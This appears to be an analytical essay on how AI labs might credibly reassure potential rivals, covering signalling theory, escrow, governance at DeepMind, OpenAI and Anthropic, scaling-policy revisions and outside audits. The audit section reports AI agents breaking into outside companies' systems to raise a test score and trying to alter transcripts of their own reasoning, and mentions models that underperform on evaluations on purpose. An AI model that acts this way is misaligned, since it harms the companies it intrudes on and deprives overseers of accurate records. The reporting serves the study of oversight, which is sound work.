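Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at the low level. A small sunk cost did no better than none, perhaps because people took a half-hearted gesture as a sign of weak resolve. However, ratings of the four signals with a cost of 0 ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, even though these signals are logically the same. That gap is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10 for every kind except reducible costs, so the wording clearly mattered a lot, and comparisons between rows are unreliable.

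Politicians seem to respond to such signals too. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that both of Fearon's signals affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a country's resolve. But these experiments all concern threats, whereas an incumbent AI lab needs people to believe that it is harmless.

### Reassurance in small steps

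Mistrust can make both sides behave worse than either wants. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* predicts that AI developers will cut more corners on safety if they cannot credibly show that they are not a threat. Kydd (2000) studied how states escape this problem, with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev as the main case. The central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

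*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out Kydd's game with simple payoffs. In each of two rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. A hostile player has the same payoffs, except that it gets 2 for exploiting the other and 1 if both cooperate.

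Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign. In a single round, a benign player would not trust the other enough to cooperate. With two rounds of equal importance, cooperating first earns a benign player 0 on average in the first round, but it lets two benign players recognize each other and earn 2 in the second. Cooperating first is therefore worth 2/3 on average, compared with 1/3 for holding back. A hostile player gets 2/3 by exploiting the other at once and only 1/3 by pretending to be benign first. So benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile players do not, which reveals each player's type.

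If the first round matters only a fifth as much as the second, pretending to be benign is worth 0.60 to the hostile player and immediate exploitation only 0.13, so it pretends. If the first round matters more than twice as much as the second, even benign players are afraid to cooperate. If it matters between two-thirds and twice as much, the first move reveals whether a player is benign or hostile. Such a range exists at any level of trust, but it shrinks as trust falls. When each player thinks the other has only a one-in-ten chance of being benign, the range runs from 0.20 to 0.25.

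Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly undergraduates, play this game for money. As Kydd's theory predicts, benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first was of medium importance. But they cooperated less often than the theory predicts, and at the lowest level of trust they failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even after a first round of medium importance. A student who misjudged a partner lost less than a dollar, so founders deciding whether to trust a lab with AGI may be even warier.

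A lab could try to build trust in steps, for instance by letting outsiders veto the release of a mid-sized model long before the lab has AGI. But AGI may matter far more than anything a lab can concede today. If the early concession matters a hundredth as much, even a hostile lab will make it and wait for AGI, unless others already had almost no trust in the lab.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues for similar reasons that it is harder for a state to show good intentions than to show resolve. A rising power cooperates while it is weak, whatever its aims, so that others do not block its rise. This made it hard for American observers to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. A young AI lab that still depends on investors, regulators and its staff has the same reason to cooperate whatever its aims. Yoder also points out that honest reassurance often requires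 a sacrifice, since a state that disarms becomes vulnerable to third parties, and voters seldom punish leaders for breaking a promise of restraint. Any lab that slows down while its competitors do not becomes vulnerable in a similar way.

### When the lab will become much more powerful

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could keep other countries from attacking first by convincing them that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the paper's model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the other country decides whether to attack. If the other country does not attack, the United States gains overwhelming power and decides whether to exploit it. An incumbent lab and a potential founder face the same sequence, except that the founder decides whether to start a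 rival lab rather than whether to attack.

Patell and Guest identify two problems for anyone who will soon have much more power. The power shift problem is that losses large enough to restrain a player today may be trivial once it is far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that a trustworthy player can become untrustworthy, because new leaders take over or because power changes the current ones.

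An example with invented numbers shows how the power shift problem affects each kind of cost. Suppose being left without a rival is worth 10 to a trustworthy lab, which would keep its promises about AGI, and 30 to an opportunist, which would gain all 30 by breaking those promises. To prove its good faith, a trustworthy lab would give up at most 10 in money, and an opportunist at most 30. The opportunist can match any sacrifice a trustworthy lab would make, so no sunk cost can show that a lab is trustworthy. A sacrifice of 20 would even be evidence of bad faith, since only an opportunist would make it.

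Patell and Guest prove the same result for their model. A sunk cost high enough to deter an aggressive state from incurring it also deters a restrained one, because the aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding an attack. Instalment costs fail in the same way. A lab that delays its models or funds safety research for ten years loses the same amount whether or not it later misuses AGI, so the loss gives it no reason to behave well once it has AGI.

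A penalty that applies only if the lab breaks its promises works better. Suppose the penalty is 35. A trustworthy lab loses nothing by accepting it. An opportunist would end up with 30 − 35 = −5 by breaking its promises and 0 by keeping them, so it keeps them. Any penalty above 30 has this effect.

Such a penalty usually does not reveal which type the lab is. In Patell and Guest's model, both types make the promise and keep it (a pooling equilibrium), so the founder is safe without knowing the lab's type. The types separate only if the aggressive one would rather fight at once than hold overwhelming power and leave it unused. An aggressive lab with that preference would refuse the penalty and tolerate a rival, which would reveal its type.

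If AGI turns out to be so valuable that the opportunist's prize is 300, the opportunist gains 265 by breaking its promises, because the penalty is still 35. AGI could also weaken enforcement. Even with a prize of only 30, a lab that could use AGI to escape the penalty half the time would face an expected penalty of 17.5, so it would gain 12.5 by breaking its promises.

### Escrow and foreclosure

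Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to punish a broken promise. If a lab has placed 35 in escrow, nobody has to extract the money later from a company that has just become very powerful. The escrow still has to be larger than the prize, and the third party has to hold it for long enough. If the lab gets its money back a year before it develops AGI, it can then break its promise without losing the escrow. Patell and Guest also worry that a sufficiently powerful state could take its assets back.

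Escrow also costs honest labs money, because they lose the use of what they deposit. At 5% a year, 35 in escrow costs the trustworthy lab 1.75 a year, which would use up its gain of 10 in less than six years. Deterring an opportunist whose prize is 300 takes an escrow of more than 300. That would cost the trustworthy lab over 15 in the first year, which is more than its gain of 10, so it would not agree.

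Patell and Guest suggest getting round this by putting computer chips in a country the signaller does not control. The owner could keep using the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them after a breach. AI labs that rent their computers are already partly in this position, although the companies they rent from are sometimes also their investors and would lose money by cutting them off. A lab could also pledge its own shares, whose value would rise with the prize, but this helps only while courts can still decide who owns the company.

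A foreclosure guarantee removes the option to misbehave instead of penalizing it, so it works equally well whether the prize for misbehaving is 30 or 300. Patell and Guest describe two forms. A developer could guarantee that its AI lacks certain dangerous abilities, or that it will refuse to use them even if its owner asks. A lab might do the second by training a model that will not help anyone, including the lab's own executives, seize power.

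Nobody can yet reliably guarantee that an AI will refuse to help with a power grab. Patell and Guest note that developers cannot consistently make models refuse requests, and that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Outsiders would have to check the known models and also rule out secret ones. A model that refuses to help with a power grab might still help build a successor that doesn't refuse, or invent something useful for a power grab. A guarantee that lasted through many generations of AI would also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong.

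Patell and Guest also discuss automatic punishments, such as a switch that cuts power to important data centres when it detects a forbidden attack. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked somewhat like this, since UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A lab could accept a similar switch, but a competitor might then fake the evidence that triggers it.

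### What changes when the players are firms

A potential founder can only compete with an incumbent, not attack it, which makes founders easier to reassure than states. The type shift problem, that a restrained state may later turn aggressive, shows why. In Patell and Guest's model, the other country holds back only if the chance of such a turn is no more than what it would lose by attacking divided by what it would lose by being conquered. If those losses are 10 and 100, the limit is 10%. With a 3% chance of a turn each year, a promise of restraint is enough to reassure the other country for three years but not for four. An attack removes the danger, while a rival lab only reduces it. If founding a rival also meant a loss of 10 but averted only a fifth of the loss of 100, the limit would rise to 50%, and the same promise would be enough for more than twenty years.

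Firms can also bind themselves in ways that states cannot, because a court can enforce a contract against a company and a government can fine it. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so fines alone may not outweigh a prize of 300. But its executives can go to prison, which remains a serious penalty however rich the company gets. This works only while the government is stronger than the lab and wants to restrain it. Patell and Guest point out that the US government might instead buy or take over what AI companies build.

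AI labs and states also answer to different people when they break a promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. But a lab's staff, customers and regulators may share the fears of the potential founder of a rival lab, so a lab that broke its promise could lose staff and business. Public promises are therefore more credible from firms than from states, though this difference shrinks once a lab no longer needs human staff.

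Sunk costs can also work for firms, depending on what the founder fears. They failed in the example because the untrustworthy lab had more to gain from having no rival, which is plausible if the founder fears a lab that wants to seize power. But a careless lab might value having no rival at 10, for the extra profit, while a careful lab that dreads a race values it at 30. Only the careful lab would then make a sacrifice of 20, so the sacrifice would distinguish the two. Delays and safety spending may therefore be reasonable evidence that a lab is not careless, though they are poor evidence that it does not want to seize power.

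### Why uncertainty helps

Patell and Guest think their measures would probably not fully reassure a country that was certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and that it wanted to abuse that power. They consider reassurance more feasible when the other country is unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it aggressively.

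Suppose a country will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance of disaster, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would abuse overwhelming power. If it is sure that the United States will gain such power, signals of restraint have to lower its estimate of abuse from 60% to 10%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that such power is possible and a 50% chance that the United States would get it, the risk of disaster starts at 15%, and signals only have to lower the estimate of abuse to 40%. Several weak measures together might achieve that. Patell and Guest add that a promise does not have to last forever if the other side expects to catch up.

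The same should be true of AI labs, so reassurance should get harder as AGI approaches and removes the doubts that made weak signals sufficient.

### Safety spending that also sells products

A sceptic might say that an AI lab's safety spending proves little about its intentions, because customers want reliable products. If a lab spends 8 units on safety research and earns 6 in extra sales, it has sacrificed only 2. If the extra sales reach 8, it has sacrificed nothing, and an opportunist would spend the same.

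States, too, rarely spend money only to send a signal. Altman and Quek (2024) found almost no clear-cut examples of sunk-cost signals between states. They argue that states prefer spending that is also useful, such as by improving their chances in a war or paying some of its costs in advance.

Patell and Guest partly agree with the sceptic. They say research into making AI models follow their specifications may have limited value as a signal, because governments and developers want such models anyway. Yoder describes a similar ambiguity between states, where an observer often cannot tell which interest explains a state's cooperation.

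But useful spending can still be evidence if it benefits only a lab that keeps its promises. For example, a lab might build secure facilities where outside inspectors can examine its models. The facilities would be worthless if the lab later locked the inspectors out. This is a reducible cost, like a bomb shelter or an escrow, and it has to be just as large to restrain an opportunist. Facilities that cost 8 would not stop a lab that stands to gain 30.

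Safety spending is also more informative when customers do not reward it, because any lab can earn money by making its products reliable. An outsider learns more when a lab gives up sales, for example by publishing serious flaws in its own models or withdrawing a popular product that failed a test. Rosenstock points out that such expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success. A lab with a comfortable lead can afford more of them than one struggling to keep up, so their absence is weaker evidence against the struggling lab.

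## Governance structures as binding promises

A lab that cannot afford expensive signals can try to bind itself through its governance. It can put a nonprofit in charge, give outsiders seats on its board, hand a special share to a trust, or publish rules for its conduct. These arrangements cost little to set up, so they should reassure a potential founder only if they would still restrain the lab when its leaders wanted to break them. That depends on who can change the rules and who besides the leaders can enforce them.

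### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders obtained a safety council as part of the deal when they sold the company to Google. The council met once, in August 2015, and over the next four years the founders tried to get something stronger. Sebastian Mallaby describes this effort, code-named Project Mario, in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his book about Demis Hassabis and DeepMind.

DeepMind's founders wanted it to become a "global interest company", a new kind of firm with obligations to the world as well as to its owner. They also wanted a board on which DeepMind, Google and independent outsiders would each have three seats, an arrangement known as 3-3-3. Five votes make a majority on a board of nine, so neither Google nor DeepMind could have outvoted the other without the support of at least two outsiders. Much would have depended on who chose those outsiders. If Google could have replaced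 one of them each year, it would have had five votes within two years.

In case Google refused, the founders also planned to leave and start a new lab with $5 billion, of which Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion. The leaders of Google's own subsidiary had become potential rivals, and the prospect of their leaving was their main leverage over Google. Suppose, for illustration, that Google valued full control at 10 and expected to lose 20 if DeepMind's leaders left. It should then have given way only if it thought they were more than 50% likely to leave. Leaving would have been hard because Google owned DeepMind's code and supplied its computers.

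Google never gave up control, and the plan had collapsed by 2019. DeepMind's staff learned only in April 2021 that Google had called off the talks, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal the following month. According to Mallaby, Hassabis came to believe that "trustless" structures, meant to work even when the parties distrust each other, do not work. People who share that belief will care more about who runs a lab than about its bylaws.

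The opposing reading is that Project Mario provides little evidence about whether such structures work, because nobody ever adopted one. It shows how hard it is to regain control of a company after selling it. The founders had the most bargaining power before they signed in 2014, when Google still needed their consent. A 3-3-3 board written into the sale might have worked well or badly. Hassabis also stayed to run Google's AI research, which gives him a reason to prefer trusting people over imposing formal limits on Google.

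Trusting people has not worked better at Google. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that its technology would not be used for things like autonomous weapons, but Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially whatever the government wants. Alex Turner, a researcher who tried to stop the agreement, resigned. By then, the people with the most reason to enforce the condition were employees of Google, the company it bound.

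DeepMind did have one independent board that operated for a while, a panel of outside reviewers it appointed in 2016 to review its health business. The panel was free to publish criticism that could embarrass DeepMind, but it had no say in the 2018 reorganization in which Google absorbed the health business and the panel ended.

### OpenAI's board uses its power

OpenAI already had much of what DeepMind's founders wanted. A nonprofit board controlled the company that built and sold its AI, and the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. The board could dismiss the chief executive and rewrite most of the company's rules. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could go to court if the nonprofit abandoned its charitable purpose.

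On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. One of the four was Helen Toner, whose study for CSET, published a few weeks earlier, had praised Anthropic for holding back Claude. Altman had complained to her about the study. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

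The directors' legal right to dismiss Altman was never in doubt. They gave in because standing by the decision would have left them in charge of an almost empty company while its staff did the same work at Microsoft. Their power to fire a chief executive failed Selten's test, because they no longer wanted to use it once everyone else had responded. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. A board whose members were all known to hold that view would have been much harder to defy.

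The directors' handling of the dispute probably contributed to their failure. They gave the public almost no evidence for their accusation, changed interim chief executives within three days, and seem to have had no plan for keeping the staff. A better-prepared board might have won. But a potential founder deciding whether to trust OpenAI could reasonably conclude that its nonprofit would win a dispute only if most of the employees, who held shares, took its side.

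In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and to end the nonprofit's control of it. After discussions with the two attorneys general, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Under the final terms of the restructuring, which took effect that October, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the business's directors, and it holds about 26% of the shares. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release, and on safety questions the directors may consider only the mission.

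Here an outside enforcer seems to have changed the result, which the board alone had failed to do in 2023. But the attorneys general also let OpenAI remove the limits on investors' profits that it had once presented as a safeguard, and they accepted that nearly the same people would sit on the boards of the nonprofit and the business it is meant to supervise. Someone who relied on the original structure in 2019 would have seen the nonprofit keep control but the profit cap removed.

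### The promise to stop competing

In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It said it was worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race without time for precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a project that was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

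The promise bound only OpenAI, which alone would decide whether a rival shared its values, was careful enough, and was close to building AGI. The wording gave only an example of what the triggering condition "might be". No rival had a right to demand help, and an attorney general would have struggled to show a court that OpenAI had broken a clause that left so much to its own judgement. The clause also did not apply while OpenAI believed it was ahead, and it gave no guidance for when several careful labs were equally close. OpenAI has never announced that another project met the condition.

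In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found that it does not mention stepping aside for another project. OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other AGI developers to "sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before proceeding further". That could involve a joint slowdown, but the statement does not commit OpenAI to anything if the others decline. OpenAI also writes that it is a much larger force in the world than it was, and promises to be open about future changes to the principles.

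OpenAI still had the old charter on its website in late June, two months after the new principles appeared, so an outsider could not tell which text governed. The company had neither repeated nor publicly withdrawn its promise to stop competing, which made it hard to hold the company to that promise.

Even a fully credible version of the clause might have encouraged new labs. Under the earlier rule for founding a rival, the danger of a race counted as 3 against founding, and an entrant went ahead if its credence in serious harm from the incumbent was above 0.30. An entrant certain that OpenAI would step aside for a safer lab could ignore that danger, which would lower the threshold to 0.15. But a lab willing to hand over its lead is unlikely to be planning to seize power, so belief in the clause should also have lowered the entrant's credence in harm. To deter an entrant who started at 0.40,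 belief in the clause would have had to lower that credence below 0.15, rather than just below 0.30.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, designed a structure meant to keep investors from taking over. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan. Anthropic became a public benefit corporation and gave a special class of shares to a trust, which would elect a growing number of directors. Critics soon questioned the trust's power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic had not published the trust's details and that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it.

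Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its sale of shares in October 2026, made the arrangement much clearer. Under it, the trust can both elect and remove its majority of the board. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a company of their own, which lets them choose the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most co-founders cannot agree how to vote their single share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public stockholders' votes. That share lapses once the company holding it has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

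The trust influences Anthropic mainly through its power over who sits on the board. If the chief executive wanted to train a dangerous model, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to order a halt or replace the chief executive, or appoint new directors who would. OpenAI's directors could take either step themselves, and they still lost. The trustees could lose in the same way, and Anthropic's employees have a formal role that OpenAI's did not. The company planned to issue them a class of shares that votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In a dispute like OpenAI's, employees who sided with the founders could vote as well as threaten to leave.

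Mowshowitz also described the trust as a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its four members in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. People with these backgrounds may be good at noticing when executives are gathering too much power. A potential founder who worries about technical carelessness would probably want at least one trustee who could tell whether a training run was dangerous.

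The founders' share only partly addresses the type shift problem, the risk that a trustworthy lab changes after others have come to trust it. The share prevents new investors from pushing the founders out, but it also protects the founders if they themselves change. In that case, the trust is the only body inside the company with the votes to resist them, and no crisis like OpenAI's five days has yet tested whether it would.

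### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Many of Anthropic's early supporters believed that it had promised not to push AI capabilities forward, but its public statements did not go that far. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This described only its publishing practice and its wishes. Anthropic did not publicly promise to stay behind other labs, and when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised the model as better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on many tests.

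Private statements by staff are harder to establish. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about a later policy change, one person recalled asking many Anthropic employees about an apparent promise not to advance the state of the art. Many of them denied that Anthropic had broken any such promise. They told the commenter to judge the company by its Responsible Scaling Policy, which they presented as an explicit commitment.

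Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now openly defends working at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a responsible lab's practices to compete for staff and customers. He concedes that this works better for a lab in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Someone who stayed out of AI in 2022 because Anthropic seemed unlikely to accelerate it would have relied on an impression, and would have had no document to cite when that impression proved wrong.

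### How the promise to pause changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, which matched more dangerous capabilities with stricter precautions. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's precautions fell behind. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025).

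The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the list of updates on Anthropic's website (2026) show how the rules changed.

| Version | Date | Some of what changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Routine assessments every six months instead of three; general standards in place of some detailed tests and controls |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
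| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Public goals and conditional promises replace the unconditional promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic makes explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust may ask for outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers |

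By July, two more versions had followed. Several of the early changes had sensible explanations. Anthropic found, for instance, that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It had also finished one round three days late, and reported this itself. Not all the changes loosened the policy, since version 3.2 gave the trust new powers. But Anthropic weakened the most important promise before it had to choose between keeping that promise and falling behind.

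Anthropic explained version 3.0 as a response to a collective action problem. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

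In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It calls the goals in its safety plans "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its progress on them publicly. It still promises to delay AI development in two situations. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it comes to believe that it has lost its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

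Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the case that people who fear a race worry about most. The second promise is also fragile, because it applies only if every competitor can show that it is careful. If each of four competitors has an independent 80% chance of being able to do so, the chance that all four can is only 41%. A fifth competitor lowers this to 33%. Anyone who founds a new lab because they distrust Anthropic therefore makes Anthropic's promise to delay less likely to apply.

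People close to the company disagreed about whether it had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change written in a personal capacity by someone at Anthropic, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions said that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author granted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus. The commenter who had asked about the frontier replied that Anthropic employees had used that image for the policy more than a dozen times.

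The defenders are right about the policy's text, but the critics have a strong case about what staff led people to believe. Those impressions matter more to someone deciding whether to found a rival lab, because few people read the clause on amendments before forming a view of a company. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to safety commitments from any lab. If so, the revision also made it harder for Anthropic's competitors to reassure anyone.

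### Flexibility and credibility

A promise that a lab can never revise would sometimes do harm. Suppose the lab's policy calls for a pause that has an 80% chance of doing 5 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 10 units of harm, because a careless rival would take the lead. A lab that had to pause regardless would do 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of good on average. A trustworthy lab that was free to decide would pause only when it helped, and would average 4 units. An untrustworthy lab with the same freedom would always find a reason not to pause, and would do 0.

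Discretion is then better than a rigid rule only if the lab is more than 50% likely to be trustworthy. People who trust Anthropic should therefore welcome version 3.0, which lets the company use its judgement, while people who doubt it should prefer the old rule, even knowing that the rule would sometimes give the wrong result. Reassurance has to work on the doubters because they are the ones who might found a competitor, and a lab loses credibility with them when it replaces rules with discretion.

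Both companies have paused without a fixed rule requiring it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said in July 2026 that OpenAI had halted training after its AI broke into outside companies' systems to improve its score on a cybersecurity test. On November 30, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the delay applies to training the company's next-generation model, while Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to a model's release. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had recently held back other launches until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model.

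These pauses are some evidence that flexible labs will stop when they see a reason to, but they are weaker as signals. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not treat the delay as a serious sacrifice. Other news may have affected the price, including rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption. A lab that planned to misbehave later would also have willingly accepted a six-week delay that raised its share price.

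Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model more capable than any before, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, and imagines AI reaching dangerous levels after six more generations of Claude. On that assumption, the waiting periods would total twelve weeks. Amodei calls the measure an experiment and hopes to formalize such steps over time, but until then Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

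A lab could keep some flexibility by letting someone else decide when an exception applies. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which cannot block them. If the trust had a veto, Anthropic could still escape a harmful rule, but only by convincing people with no shares in the company. The trustees might be slow, or too close to management to say no. Even so, a veto would have made the February 2026 revision more persuasive to outsiders, because somebody independent could have blocked it.

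### Can a company bind itself not to race?

American law offers several ways to make such a promise, but each has a weakness. The most direct is to write a limit into the certificate of incorporation, the document that defines a company's powers. Delaware law lets a certificate restrict what the board may do and require the consent of a particular class of shares for any amendment. A lab could give an outside body a single share whose only right was to veto the removal of the limit. The limit would have to be something a judge could measure, such as the computing used in one training run, because courts usually defer to directors about whether development is "responsible". But technical progress would probably make any fixed number obsolete within a few years.

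Public benefit corporation status binds a company less than the name suggests. Members of the public cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. Delaware law lets stockholders of a listed company sue if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so a wealthy critic could buy enough of them to sue. But the directors only have to balance profit, the interests of the people the company's conduct affects, and its stated purpose, and a court will generally uphold any balance that informed and disinterested directors could reasonably have chosen.

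A contract needs another party, and the two parties can agree to cancel it. A lab's investors or suppliers might be glad to release it from a promise to go slowly. Courts in the United States also refuse to enforce a payment for breach if it is a penalty, meaning that it is far out of proportion to the loss the other party could expect. The contracts that worked in theory may therefore be unenforceable, because their penalty of 35 restrained an opportunist by exceeding the prize of 30, regardless of the other party's loss. Lawyers can sometimes avoid this problem by presenting the payment as the price of an option to race, but a lab that relied on this would risk a lawsuit when the promise mattered most.

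Competition law is another difficulty, because a court may treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an illegal restraint of trade. A company can lawfully slow down on its own, and competitors can often cooperate lawfully on safety standards. Stopping work to assist a rival, as OpenAI once promised to do, could raise the same legal question as an agreement to slow down. The law is therefore more permissive of a unilateral pause, which Anthropic considers dangerous, than of the joint pause it says it wants. Partly for this reason, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government in July to help build the means of slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026).

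Legislation can turn a voluntary policy into a duty. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework. California's law also requires the largest developers to follow the framework they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The developer writes the framework and may revise it if it publishes its reasons, so the law makes a promise enforceable only until the company changes it. A developer could not revise a statutory limit on the pace of development, and the limit would apply equally to any new lab founded out of distrust of the old ones.

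## Checks and enforcement by outsiders

A rule restrains a lab only if someone can find out that the lab has broken it and can penalize the lab for it. People who might found a rival lab can seldom do either. A researcher who resigns loses access to the lab's systems, and a wealthy outsider never had access. They have to rely on an inspector who can see inside the lab and on someone with the power to act on the inspector's findings.

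### What a doubter would want to know

| Question about the lab | What outsiders can check today | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How capable are its internal models? | Evaluations, which are sets of test tasks, on the models it hands over | A stronger model it keeps back, or a model that does badly on purpose |
| How does it use them? | Interviews with staff, logs, figures for AI use | Uses that nobody logged, or logs that an AI has altered |
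| Does it follow its safety rules? | Audits, and attempts to get past its monitoring | Exceptions made between audits |
| Does it run hidden projects? | Accounts of its computing power, reports from whistleblowers | Computers it rents under another name, or secret work labelled as something else |
| Who controls the results? | Charters, share registers, stock market filings | Private agreements, copied weights, a model trained to obey one person |

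METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does much of this checking. METR's *Updates*, a running list of its work, includes evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Outsiders learn more from such exercises than from a written policy, because the exercises show whether the monitoring works when someone tries to evade it, though only as it stood at the time.

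In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warns that labs run powerful models internally with safeguards switched off, so published tests may not represent the models' actual use. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said the agents had tried to modify the transcripts of their own reasoning. A lab could therefore unintentionally mislead an inspector even if it handed over all its logs.

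### Why absence is hardest to prove

However many inspections a lab passes, it could still have a secret project somewhere the inspectors didn't look. Suppose a potential entrant thinks there is a 20% chance that the lab has a secret project in one of its 20 data centres. Inspectors who visit five of them at random would have a 25% chance of finding the project if it existed, so a clean result lowers the entrant's estimate only to about 16%. Visiting 15 and finding nothing lowers it to about 6%. Visiting all 20 would rule out a secret project if the list of data centres were complete. But if any secret project had a 30% chance of being somewhere else, the estimate would fall only to about 7%, even if the inspectors searched all 20 perfectly.

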